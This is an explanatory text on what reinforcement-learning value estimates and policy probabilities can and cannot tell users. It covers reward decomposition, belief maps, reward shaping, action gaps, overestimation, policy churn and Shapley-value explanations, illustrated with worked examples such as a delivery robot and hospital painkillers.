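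Learning the components of a Q-value separately is harder than learning the total alone. MacGlashan and colleagues tested several versions on eight simulated control tasks, and the simplest performed significantly worse than the ordinary agent. It needed two corrections. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overoptimism, and the simple version took the lower estimate separately for each component. The first correction takes all the components from whichever critic has the lower total. The second reduces conflicts between components that pull the network's shared weights in different directions. With both corrections, the agent slightly outperformed the ordinary one on average, though its scores varied more.

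*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies two remaining limits. Developers have to know before training how the reward breaks down, and each component is still a single number that does not show which aspects of the state affected it. The energy component of −2.8 in house 1 is also a sum over time, chance and paths, so it could stand for one expensive evening or a slightly higher bill all week.

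### Recording the expected visits

Yau and colleagues keep the future states instead. Alongside each Q-value, their agent learns a **belief map** H(s,a), a list with one entry for every pair of state and action in the environment. Each entry estimates how often the agent will visit that pair, with later visits discounted like later rewards. The update copies Q-learning but replaces the reward with a record of the visit:

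H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a*) − H(s,a) ]

The term 1(s,a) is a list with a 1 for the state-action pair just visited and 0 everywhere else. The term a* is the greedy action in the next state. Multiplying every entry by the reward for its pair and summing the results should give the Q-value.

For the delivery robot's detour, the finished map has 1 for going up from D, 0.9 for going right from A, 0.81 for going right from B and 0.729 for going down from C. Only the last move earns a reward, so the Q-value of going up from D is 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. On the third training run, the Q-value of going right from B rose to 4.50, so the map's entry for going down from C would be 0.45, half the correct 0.9. The estimate already used the correct reward for the parcel, but gave too little weight to the move that earns it.

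Yau and colleagues prove that H and Q agree after every update if both start at zero. They agree at the start because zero visits times any reward is zero, which matches the Q-value. Each update uses the same step size, discount factor and next action for both, so it preserves the agreement. If H starts from random numbers, the two may disagree at the start, so the proof doesn't apply. H still converges to the true visits eventually, but until then it may not match the Q-values it is supposed to explain.

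The guarantee does not hold for neural networks because they start from random weights. Starting both networks with outputs of zero would not fully restore it, because adjusting shared weights changes many entries at once, and the two networks will change differently. Yau and colleagues trained such networks for cartpole and a taxi game and report that the maps usefully approximated what the agents had learned. But they warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and "correct" behaviour that was not faulty.

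In the taxi game, Yau and colleagues compared the maps for the best and second-best actions to answer a contrastive question: why did the agent prefer one to the other? In one state, the agent had learned two different but equally good routes, the same ambiguity as in their chain. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

Belief maps grow quickly with the size of the problem. The delivery robot's Q-table has 12 entries, and a full set of maps would have 12 × 12 = 144. For cartpole, the Q-network had 2 outputs and the map network had 648, even after Yau and colleagues divided the measurements into coarse bins. They therefore recommend the method mainly for small problems whose states are easy to display. They suggest that larger agents could record concepts people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of complete states.

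### Separating the time steps

Towers and colleagues replace the Q-value with a list of N + 1 numbers, which they call **temporal reward decomposition**. The first N entries are the expected discounted rewards for each of the next N steps, and the last entry holds everything after that:

[ E(R₀), γE(R₁), …, γᴺ⁻¹E(Rₙ₋₁), everything later ]

Here Rᵢ is the reward i steps ahead, so the drone's two rows of rewards are lists of this kind. During training, the target for the first entry is the reward the agent received. The targets for the other entries come from the next state's list, discounted once more and shifted one place later, with the last two entries merged. Many incorrect lists add up to the correct total, and when Towers and colleagues trained the network on the total alone, it did not learn the correct list.

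Developers can group several steps in each entry to look further ahead without a longer list. Six entries of five steps cover the same 30 steps as thirty entries of one step, but they show less precisely when a reward will arrive. The last entry, which covers all later rewards, can also hold a large share of the value. Towers and colleagues' example agents for Atari video games used a discount factor of 0.99 and 40 separate steps. If such an agent earned the same reward at every step forever, the last entry would hold 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of its value.

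These agents' rewards were mostly 0 or 1, so each expected reward was also the probability of scoring at that step. In Space Invaders, one list of expected rewards showed a high probability of scoring 6 and 15 steps ahead, with later rewards spread over several steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brought a reward slightly sooner, and after that the two lists were almost the same. A user who saw only the gap between the Q-values could not tell this short delay from a lasting loss.

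A list of rewards does not show what the agent will do to earn them. Ruggeri and colleagues' method, Temporal Policy Decomposition, can predict any outcome that a user defines, such as running out of fuel. For an outcome o, it estimates the expected amount h steps ahead if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards:

O_h(s,a) = E[ o at step h | start in s, take a, then follow the policy ]

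If o is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability of the event at that step. The method learns sums of outcomes up to each horizon, then subtracts neighbouring sums to isolate each step. The explanation leaves out anything after the last horizon H. For outcomes between −1 and 1, the missing part of the discounted sum is at most γᴴ / (1 − γ).

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. Before the taxi moved, the method predicted what it would do with different amounts of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finish after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18.

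In another state, the agent preferred driving south to driving east. Driving south led quickly to the passenger, but the taxi had a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. Driving east led to the petrol station first, although the overall risk of running out was similar. An owner would want to know these odds but could not have learned them from the two Q-values.

The predictions were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001 when Ruggeri and colleagues compared them with exact calculations, but some individual errors were large. For actions the policy would choose, the worst error in a probability, averaged across ten training runs, was between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event. For actions it would not choose, this average reached 0.78 for one event. Contrastive questions are about those actions, so a user who relies on a single comparison could occasionally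 be badly misled.

### Explaining an agent that already exists

Someone who already depends on a trained agent may not be able to have it built again. The methods differ in how much of the training they change or repeat:

| Method | What developers have to do |
|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Divide the reward into types, then train with one value per type |
| Belief maps | Update the maps alongside the Q-values throughout training |
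| Temporal reward decomposition | Change the network's output and retrain, possibly starting from an existing agent |
| Temporal Policy Decomposition | Leave the agent as it is and train separate predictors for its policy |

Towers and colleagues measured the effect of retraining on Atari agents. The new agent learned from the old agent's stored experience and imitated its choices, and then continued to learn by playing. With 25 separate steps in the list, the retrained agents scored at least as well as the originals:

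| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274. The retrained agents built on their predecessors' experience, so their higher scores do not show that the method improves play. But the scores suggest that keeping the timing of rewards need not make an agent worse, at least in three games with frequent rewards.

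But retraining produces a new agent. Although its Q-values came close to those of the original, its lists describe its own estimates, so they explain the original's past decisions only where the two agents agree. A hospital could not use the retrained agent to establish why the original made a particular treatment choice last month.

Temporal Policy Decomposition avoids this problem because the policy stays the same. It can also separate the kinds of reward for a finished agent, if the developers know what those kinds are. It needs further experience in the environment or a simulator, including of actions that the agent would normally avoid. Because it learns from what happens, it describes the consequences of an action rather than the estimate that led the agent to choose it. For the badly trained blackjack agent, it would give the true odds of going bust, which would make the decision to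 stop drawing look even stranger.

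## What the size of a value estimate can and cannot tell a user

A user who cannot have an agent retrained may still see its Q-values, as numbers or bars on a screen. They cannot safely assume that the heating agent's 6.2 for medium is a good score, or that its lead of 0.4 over low shows a mild preference.

### Adding the same amount to every action

At 17 °C the heating agent's Q-values are 4.2 for off, 5.8 for low, 6.2 for medium and 5.4 for high. If someone added 100 to all four, medium would still have the highest value and the agent would still choose it. Random exploration with probability ε would not change either, because it depends only on which action is highest. In Boltzmann exploration, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its Q-value, divided by a constant T. Adding c to every Q-value multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels:

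e^((Q(s,a)+c)/T) / Σ e^((Q(s,b)+c)/T) = e^(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(s,b)/T)

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, calls a policy advantage-based if its probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, and notes that almost all policies in reinforcement learning are of this kind. Adding a constant c to every Q-value in a state leaves these differences unchanged, so nobody can tell from such an agent's behaviour whether c is 0 or 100, and c may be different in every state.

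Offsets like this arise from **reward shaping**, the use of extra rewards like those for flying slowly in Lunar Lander. Careless shaping can ruin a policy. If the delivery robot earned a bonus each time it entered cell C, it might step back and forth between B and C and never deliver the parcel. Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe form in 1999, which Wiewiora restates. Developers give each state a potential Φ(s), and every move earns the discounted change in potential:

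F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot now pays on leaving C for what it gained on entering, so no loop makes a profit. Over a run through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, and the same happens all the way along. States that end a run have a potential of 0, so only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every run from s₀ loses the same amount whatever the agent does:

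Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The best action in each state therefore stays the best. Advantages do not change, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also shows.

Comparisons between states do not survive. Suppose the robot's developers set each cell's potential to 4 minus its distance from F in moves, and F's potential to 0 because the run ends there. With γ = 0.9, the highest Q-value in each cell of the detour changes as follows:

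| Cell | Potential | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 7.29 | 5.29 |
| A | 1 | 8.10 | 7.10 |
| B | 2 | 9.00 | 7.00 |
| C | 3 | 10.00 | 7.00 |

In D, the value of going up is still 0.29 higher than that of going right. But A now has a higher value than B, even though the robot in A is one move further from delivering the parcel. This is because the robot has already collected some of its reward for progress by the time it reaches B. Someone watching the display would see the value fall and then stay the same while the delivery went exactly as planned.

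Wiewiora proves that developers can get the same effect without shaping rewards by adding Φ(s) to every Q-table entry for each state s before training starts. If this agent and a shaped agent go through the same experience, they make identical corrections after every move, so their entries for each state always differ by Φ(s) and they choose each action with the same probability. Two agents can therefore learn from the same events and behave identically while displaying different value estimates.

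A screen could show advantages instead, which would remove the misleading comparison between states but would also remove information. The subtraction that recovered the delivery robot's rewards from its finished Q-table would not work with advantages, because they are the same with and without shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that this kind of ambiguity carries over to anything calculated from the same numbers, so no chart of the advantages could recover the rewards. Developers who used shaping could publish the potentials, and users could then add them back to the Q-values.

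Users also need to know the units to judge the size of a value estimate. If the heating agent's developers multiplied every reward by ten, medium's lead over low would grow from 0.4 to 4, but the greedy action would stay the same. A lead of 0.26 has a clear meaning in the drone example because each point is a coin. The tenant does not know what a point of the heating agent's reward is worth, so cannot tell whether a lead of 0.4 is large.

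### Why close values do not mean harmless mistakes

The **action gap** is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state. The heating agent's gap at 17 °C is 0.4, out of a value of 6.2, so the tenant might conclude that switching to low would be only slightly worse.

That is true of switching once. The Q-value of 5.8 assumes that the agent chooses low now and goes back to its own policy half an hour later. Suppose the tenant overrules it every half hour, the room stays between 16 and 18 °C, and γ = 0.9. The total loss is then:

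0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.9² × 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.0

The expected return falls from 6.2 to 2.2. The tenant who asks "why not low?" probably means low for the whole evening, and the table has no entry for that.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that can eat cake for a reward of 1 or abstain for nothing. Each slice carries a 50% risk of putting the agent in a bad state permanently, and the paper sets the penalty so that abstaining is better by a small amount ε (a different ε from the one in exploration). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, abstaining is worth 0, eating once and then abstaining is worth −0.1, and always eating is worth −0.1 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ −0.18. An error of 0.1 in the estimates can make the agent eat every time, which is the worst policy available.

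To make such errors less likely, Bellemare and colleagues changed the learning rule. If an action leaves the agent in the same state, their rule calculates the action's value as if the agent will repeat it. Eating now has a value of −0.18 and abstaining still has a value of 0, so the best policy is the same but the gap is almost twice as wide. On Atari games, agents trained with rules of this kind significantly outperformed the original deep Q-learning agent, DQN. The change improves learning, but it also makes the gap on a user's screen depend partly on the developers' choice of learning rule, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that more is at stake.

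Small gaps between action values also make wrong choices more likely. Andrews, Dibek and Palyutina (2020), in *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines*, compared two problems small enough to calculate the true Q-values. In the first, an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. In the second, an agent controls a traffic light at a crossroads and loses points for long queues. At each step, it keeps the light as it is or switches to the next phase. Falling through the ice is final, but the agent can correct a wrong choice at the traffic light within a few steps, so the true values of its two actions are always close.

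The agent coped well with the lake. In one position it overestimated a wrong move by 10.2 and still chose correctly, because the right move was better by 16.3. The traffic light left much less room for error. Here are the values when the light is green for an empty road and one car is waiting on the other:

| | Switch | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| True Q-value | −1,431.2 | −1,438.0 |
| Learned Q-value | −1,176.4 | −774.6 |

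In one of the 16 states that Andrews and colleagues list, switching the light is better than keeping it by 6.8, but after a million training steps the agent valued keeping it 401.8 higher. A user would probably take such a wide lead as a sign of confidence. The agent ranked the actions in the wrong order in two of the 16 states. Andrews and colleagues warn that although one wrong choice does little harm here, small losses add up when an agent keeps choosing wrongly.

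### Why estimates tend to be too high

The learned values for the traffic light were also too high, which is a common fault in value-based agents. One cause is the maximum in the Q-learning target. Suppose the next state offers two actions, both with a true value of 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low:

| First estimate | Second estimate | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|
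| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two estimates is 5.5 on average. With four actions the average would be 5.88, because having more estimates makes it more likely that at least one is too high. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. If γ = 0.9 and the same excess of 0.5 arose at every step, the values would eventually be too high by 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5.

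Double Q-learning reduces this error by keeping two sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to value it. In the example, the second set would value the chosen action at 5 on average if its errors were independent of the first set's. Van Hasselt and colleagues published a version for neural networks, Double DQN, in 2016. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) lists it among many attempts to correct values that are too high or too low.

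These corrections have not made the numbers reliable. The traffic-light agent used double Q-learning, and all 32 of its listed values were still above the true ones. Taking the maximum may not be the cause. Andrews and colleagues found that training on a state moved its values toward the true ones on average, but updates for other states kept moving them away again. Longer training seemed unlikely to help, because the errors were no longer shrinking. This was one agent on one small problem, so it shows that a later agent can have badly inflated values but not how common this is.

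An equal error in every action's estimate would not affect the agent's choice. In the example with one waiting car, though, the agent overestimated switching by about 255 and keeping by about 663, which reversed their order. A user cannot correct this by subtracting the same amount from every estimate. Some methods, such as soft actor-critic, use the lower of two critics' estimates, which can instead make values too low.

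### Rankings that change from one update to the next

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single training update changes the greedy action. They compared the current network's greedy actions in stored game positions with those of the older copy of the network used to stabilise training, when that copy was exactly one update behind. Across 15 Atari games, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network.

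An agent of this kind goes through about ten million updates. Each update changes its greedy action in about 10% of states, so the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. By comparison, when the researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, its label for an average image changed about ten times. They also asked more than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the researchers found that it takes only one. Even late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5% of the greedy actions.

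Schaul and colleagues call this **policy churn**, and they tested several explanations for it:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some actions do the same thing | Give the agent the full set of actions, including redundant ones | Little change |
| The agent's experience keeps changing | Train on data from a fixed policy | Little change |
| The targets keep moving | Train on the returns of whole runs | Little change |
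| Action gaps are small | Use a learning rule that widens them | Much less churn |
| The network is deep | Train only a linear function | Far less churn |

The proposed explanation has two parts, and both are needed. First, every update to a deep network can change the values of all states and actions, and the updates are noisy, partly because each one uses a small sample of experience (32 moves in Double DQN). Second, when two actions have nearly equal values, a slight change is enough to reverse their ranking.

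An agent can still score well despite this churn because many changes in its preferred action make no difference. A character in mid-fall lands in the same place whichever way the player pushes the joystick, and going up and then left leads to the same spot as going left and then up. Churn even helps the agent explore. In many games, Double DQN learned well without deliberate random actions, but its performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed the churn from its behaviour.

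The network stops changing when training ends, so the agent's ranking of actions is stable from then on. But if the developers had stopped training one update earlier, the agent would have preferred a different action in perhaps one state in twenty. If a user asks why the agent chose left over right in one of those states, part of the answer is when training ended.

Policy-based agents churn too. Tang and Berseth found it in PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and in two actor-critic methods, TD3 and soft actor-critic. PPO limits how far an update can move the policy, but it applies this limit only to states in the current batch, so the policy may move further elsewhere. In actor-critic agents, an update to the critic also changes its values for states outside the batch, which sends the actor's next update in a slightly wrong direction. That update changes the actor's choices in other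 states as well, and the critic then learns from those choices. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the **chain effect**.

To weaken it, they penalise the network for changing its outputs on a second, separate batch. For Q-values, the penalty is:

average of [ Q_now(s,a) − Q_previous(s,a) ]² over the second batch

This reduced churn and usually improved learning. When a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, using networks four times the normal width, its average score rose from 3,014 to 4,917. Churn also helps exploration, but agents seem to need much less of it than they have. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent kept most of the benefit when the network choosing its actions changed only once in about a thousand updates.

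### Values for a policy the agent no longer follows

A Q-value may assume a different policy for later moves from the one the agent follows in use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes an agent trained to play a strategy game. Each turn, it had to attack one of four areas of the map, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damaging allies. Its developers had used reward decomposition, which gives each type of reward its own value. After 30,000 games, the agent played well and appeared never to attack an ally unless it had no other option. Yet its values for damage to allies were strongly negative, often even for attacks on enemies, a pattern the researchers called "paranoia".

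They traced it to the learning method, SARSA. Where Q-learning uses the best action in the next state, SARSA uses the action a′ that the agent really takes there, which may be a random one:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

During training, the agent acted at random 90% of the time at first and 10% of the time by the end. Some of those random actions hit allies. Suppose one of the four areas always contains an ally, and attacking it loses 100 points. With random actions 10% of the time, the agent hits the ally by accident in 2.5% of its turns, an average loss of 2.5 points per turn. With γ = 0.9, these future accidents would take up to 0.9 × 2.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 22.5 points off the value of attacking an enemy now. The random actions and the accidents they caused stopped after training, but the values still included the expected losses.

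A user who saw those values might conclude that attacking this enemy would endanger an ally, or that the agent expected to attack its own side. Reward decomposition worked as intended, since it separated the damage to allies from everything else, but it could not show that the damage came from random actions the agent no longer took.

The imagined accidents can affect the agent's choice only if they lower some actions' values more than others. This can happen because an agent that survives longer has more turns in which to hit an ally. On the same assumptions, the value of an attack that leaves the agent with ten more turns falls by 14.7 points, while the value of one that leaves it with two more turns falls by 4.3. The agent could then prefer the attack that gets it killed sooner.

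### Does the ranking still show what the agent prefers?

Users could sensibly ignore the size of the numbers and look only at their order within one state. Adding an offset or changing the unit doesn't affect the order, and a greedy agent by definition takes the top-ranked action. The ranking also shows the agent's second choice, which its behaviour does not. If the heater's medium setting broke, the tenant could tell from the table that the agent would choose low at 17 °C.

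The ranking is therefore a sound prediction of the agent's choices, but it is weaker evidence about which action is better. The traffic light agent, for example, ranked a green light for an empty road first. The lower places in a ranking are especially doubtful because the agent has usually tried those actions less. After four training runs, the delivery robot's table correctly ranks going up from D above going right, but the 0 for going right is just the table's starting value.

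The order does not reveal the agent's reasons either, since medium ranks above low in both house 1 and house 2.

Developers could at least help users check whether a ranking is stable by saving copies of the network from the last few thousand updates and reporting how many rank medium above low. If half do, the choice is close to arbitrary. If nearly all do, the preference is not just a result of the final update, although every copy could still contain the same error.

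## What a learned policy leaves out

For each state, a policy-based agent gives its users action probabilities, such as 90% for one action and 10% for another, rather than Q-values. Returns shaped those probabilities during training, but the policy does not store the returns. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a training loop that collects a batch of runs, uses it to adjust the actor and the critic, then discards it and collects a new one. Only the accumulated adjustments remain in the parameters, and many different sets of returns could have produced the same adjustments.

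### Two wards, one policy

Suppose an agent in a hospital chooses between two painkillers, and its reward is the number of hours of relief a patient gets. In ward 1, drug A gives 10 hours and drug B gives 9. In ward 2, where the pain is more severe, A gives 1 hour and B gives none. The policy has one adjustable number for each drug, h_A and h_B, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

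π(A) = e^(h_A) / (e^(h_A) + e^(h_B))

At the start the two numbers are equal, so the agent chooses each drug half the time.

| | Ward 1 | Ward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from A | 10 | 1 |
| Relief from B | 9 | 0 |
| Average relief, V | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of A | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Advantage of B | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The policy-gradient update multiplies the advantage by the gradient. For h_A, the gradient is 1 − π(A) if the agent drew A and −π(A) if it drew B. The expected change in h_A is the same in both wards:

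α [ 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) ] = 0.25α

The number for B falls by the same amount. As A becomes more probable, the advantages change identically in both wards. If both agents subtract the exact value V and happen to draw the same drugs in the same order, their policies will match exactly.

Now suppose the hospital runs out of drug A. In ward 1, a nurse can give B instead, and the patient loses an hour of relief. In ward 2, B is worthless, so the nurse should ask the doctor for something else. The policy doesn't show the nurse which to do, because it gives 90% for A and 10% for B in both wards. A value-based agent would have learned values of 10 for A and 9 for B in ward 1, and 1 and 0 in ward 2. As long as the developers had not used reward shaping, the nurse could have used those values to decide.

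A policy's probabilities have to add up to 1, so the policy can only record how the drugs compare with each other. Training it without subtracting V would not preserve the missing information, because the subtraction does not change the expected update.

Even the size of the difference may disappear. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a common variant of the update that divides the advantages by their standard deviation. In the example, advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 become +1 and −1. If A gave 10 hours and B gave none, the advantages of +5 and −5 would become +1 and −1 too. When a batch mixes many kinds of decision, the program divides all the advantages by the same figure, so larger differences within that batch still produce larger adjustments.

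### What a probability of 0.9 means

A figure of 90% beside drug A is only the probability that the agent will choose A. A user may misread it to mean that the agent is 90% sure, or that A is much better than B. The next table shows how that probability grows from 50% if every update equals its expected value and the step size is 0.1.

| Difference in relief | Updates | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
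| 1 hour | 18 | 0.70 |
| 1 hour | 66 | 0.90 |
| 1 hour | 540 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 hours | 66 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 hours | 660 | 0.90 |

With ten times as much training, a six-minute difference leads to the same probability of 0.90 as a one-hour difference. With unlimited training, the probability approaches 1 for any difference.

An agent can also assign a high probability to an action it has not tested thoroughly. If the update omitted V(s), a single trip through the wet cell could make the delivery robot almost certain to choose that route again, even though it was the worse one. Real updates are also noisy. Ilyas and colleagues compared the update directions that two policy-gradient methods computed from about 2,000 moves, the usual amount, with directions computed from ten million. The directions from the smaller samples correlated poorly with those from the larger ones, and sometimes the correlation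 was zero or negative. A probability of 50% may mean that two actions are equally good or that the agent has learned nothing about the state.

Developers also influence the probabilities directly. Many add an **entropy bonus**, an extra score for spreading probability evenly over the actions, so that the agent keeps exploring. Entropy is H = −Σ π(a) log π(a), and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. If g is the difference in relief and β (beta) is the weight of the bonus, the agent in the wards maximises π(A) × g + βH, up to a constant. The maximum is where

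log [ π(A) / π(B) ] = g / β

With the same drugs and a difference of one hour, the probability of A settles at 0.99 if β is 0.2, 0.90 if β is 0.455, and 0.73 if β is 1.

This formula also provides an exception. Maximum-entropy methods, such as soft actor-critic, count the bonus as part of the return at every step, and call β the temperature. Once such a policy is optimal, a user who knows the temperature can recover the difference between two Q-values:

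Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂) = β log [ π(a₁|s) / π(a₂|s) ]

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of 0.455, the difference between the drugs is 0.455 × log 9, or 1.0 hour. The probabilities then measure this difference, though in longer tasks it includes bonuses for acting randomly later as well as rewards, and trained policies are only approximately optimal. The nurse still could not tell which ward she was in, because the difference is one hour in both.

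### Asking the critic

Most policy-based agents have a critic during training, and developers could keep it in the finished product for users. If the policy chooses A 90% of the time, an accurate critic would give 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9 in ward 1 and 0.9 in ward 2. The nurse would learn that patients in ward 1 can expect a lot of relief. She still would not know what B does there, because the average would also be 9.9 if A gave 11 hours and B gave none. A critic that learns V(s) rates the situation under the current policy, not each action. To compare the actions, she would need a critic that learns Q-values, like the one in soft actor-critic.

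Ilyas and colleagues also tested how accurate critics are. They used PPO and an older method, TRPO, to train agents to control simulated walking and hopping robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In both methods, the critic learns from targets made by adding an estimated advantage to its own previous value. On moves held out from training, the critics' values closely matched such targets but differed by about 50% from the returns the agents actually earned. Both errors were small on the moves used for training, but a user would consult the critic about new situations, where the larger error applies.

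A critic can help train an agent even when its estimates are so inaccurate that they would badly mislead a person. If the update uses the return of the whole run, subtracting a wrong value or no value makes learning noisier than subtracting an accurate one, but doesn't change the expected update. If the critic's estimate replaces part of the return, a wrong value can also push the actor in the wrong direction (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In the robot experiments, the critics reduced the noise much less than accurate values would have, yet agents trained without a critic earned just over a tenth as much reward.

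Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, improve the critic by periodically copying it, adding small random changes to the weights of some copies and large ones to others, and keeping whichever version has the lowest error on recent experience. They report better value predictions and higher returns on simulated robots. Developers who have a simulator can also estimate value without the critic by running the policy many times from the same situation and averaging the returns, but this takes many simulated moves. For their comparison of noise levels, Ilyas and colleagues fitted the "true" value function to five million moves, while each of their training updates used 2,048.

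### Acting and predicting need different information

Even an accurate critic would not be a reliable guide to the policy, because the two may depend on different facts. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) shows this with two levels of Ninja, an arcade-style game in the Procgen collection. The opening screens have the same layout but different backgrounds, and the correct move in both is to go right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and reaching the goal earns 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening position would be worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one.

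The agent sees only part of the level, so it cannot see how far away the goal is. But the short level has a black background and the long level has a blue one. A critic can predict the return more accurately by associating black with a high value, although the colour has no effect on the game. If a user asked why the value was low, a correct answer would mention the blue background, but the same answer would be wrong if the user asked why the agent went right.

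When the actor and critic share a network, features like the background can also affect the policy and make it do badly on new levels. Separate networks had worked poorly in earlier research because the policy's own learning signal is sparse and noisy, so Raileanu and Fergus also trained the policy network to predict advantages. In one version, they trained a second network to tell from the policy network's features which of two screens came first in a run, and trained the policy network to make this impossible. They wanted a policy that did not depend on how many steps remained, so they deliberately removed this information.

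*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives an extreme example, an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent sees a list of specifications, the parts on the line and the part up for inspection, which it accepts or rejects. The most compact internal description that still lets the actor choose perfectly has only two states, "accept" and "reject". A supervisor could learn from that description that a part was rejected, but not what was wrong with it. The critic, which estimates the expected return, needs more information because the return also depends on things like how many parts are left.

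Real actors do not compress this far. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen games and measured how much information the networks' internal features contained, first with a shared network and then with separate ones:

| Information about | Change in the actor | Change in the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Which action led from one screen to the next | +23% | −48% |
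| Whether two screens follow one another | −96% | +324% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |

The first three rows fit the idea that the actor and the critic specialise. The last row is evidence against a simple version of that idea, since the separate actor's features held more information about future returns. A policy's output leaves out the value of a situation, but the network that produces the output may still contain some information about that value.

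### Explaining the agent or explaining the forecast

Some researchers have tried to explain agents by calculating how much each feature of the state contributes to the critic's value. They use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. A member's share is the average amount by which the earnings change when that member joins, across every order in which the members could join. Here the features are the members and the critic's value is the earnings.

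Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use a grid of four squares to show that knowing a feature can change the predicted return without changing what the agent does or earns. The goals are directly above the grid, so the best move is always north. Each move loses 1 point and reaching a goal earns 10, so the two lower squares are worth 8 and the two upper ones 9. With no information about the agent's position, the predicted return is the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not the column is already known, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But an agent that did not know its row would still go north and earn the same return.

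The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so every position has a value of 0 and every square gets a Shapley value of 0. Even when the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block or lose, an analysis of the critic gives those marks no importance, although they are the obvious reason for the agent's move.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates three things an explanation might be about. **Behaviour** is the agent's choice of action, **outcomes** are what the choice leads to, such as the return, and **predictions** are estimates of those outcomes. The paper's example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, but the route to the left is just as short. The second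 sign points left and gives 2 miles, and turning right there would take the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving.

| Junction | What the Shapley values explain | Direction on sign | Distance on sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Behaviour: probability of turning right | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| First | Outcome: return | 0 | 0 |
| First | Prediction of the return | −0.25 | −0.25 |
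| Second | Behaviour: probability of turning left | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second | Outcome: return | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Second | Prediction of the return | +0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the return, because both routes are equally long. At the second, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn at random and expect 4 points instead of 9. The two features share this difference of 5 equally. Together they raise the prediction by only 0.5, from an average of 8.5 to 9, because the second sign shows that the car is close to its destination. A passenger who asked whether the sign mattered would get three different answers, and the answer based on an estimate like the critic's would make the second sign look unimportant.

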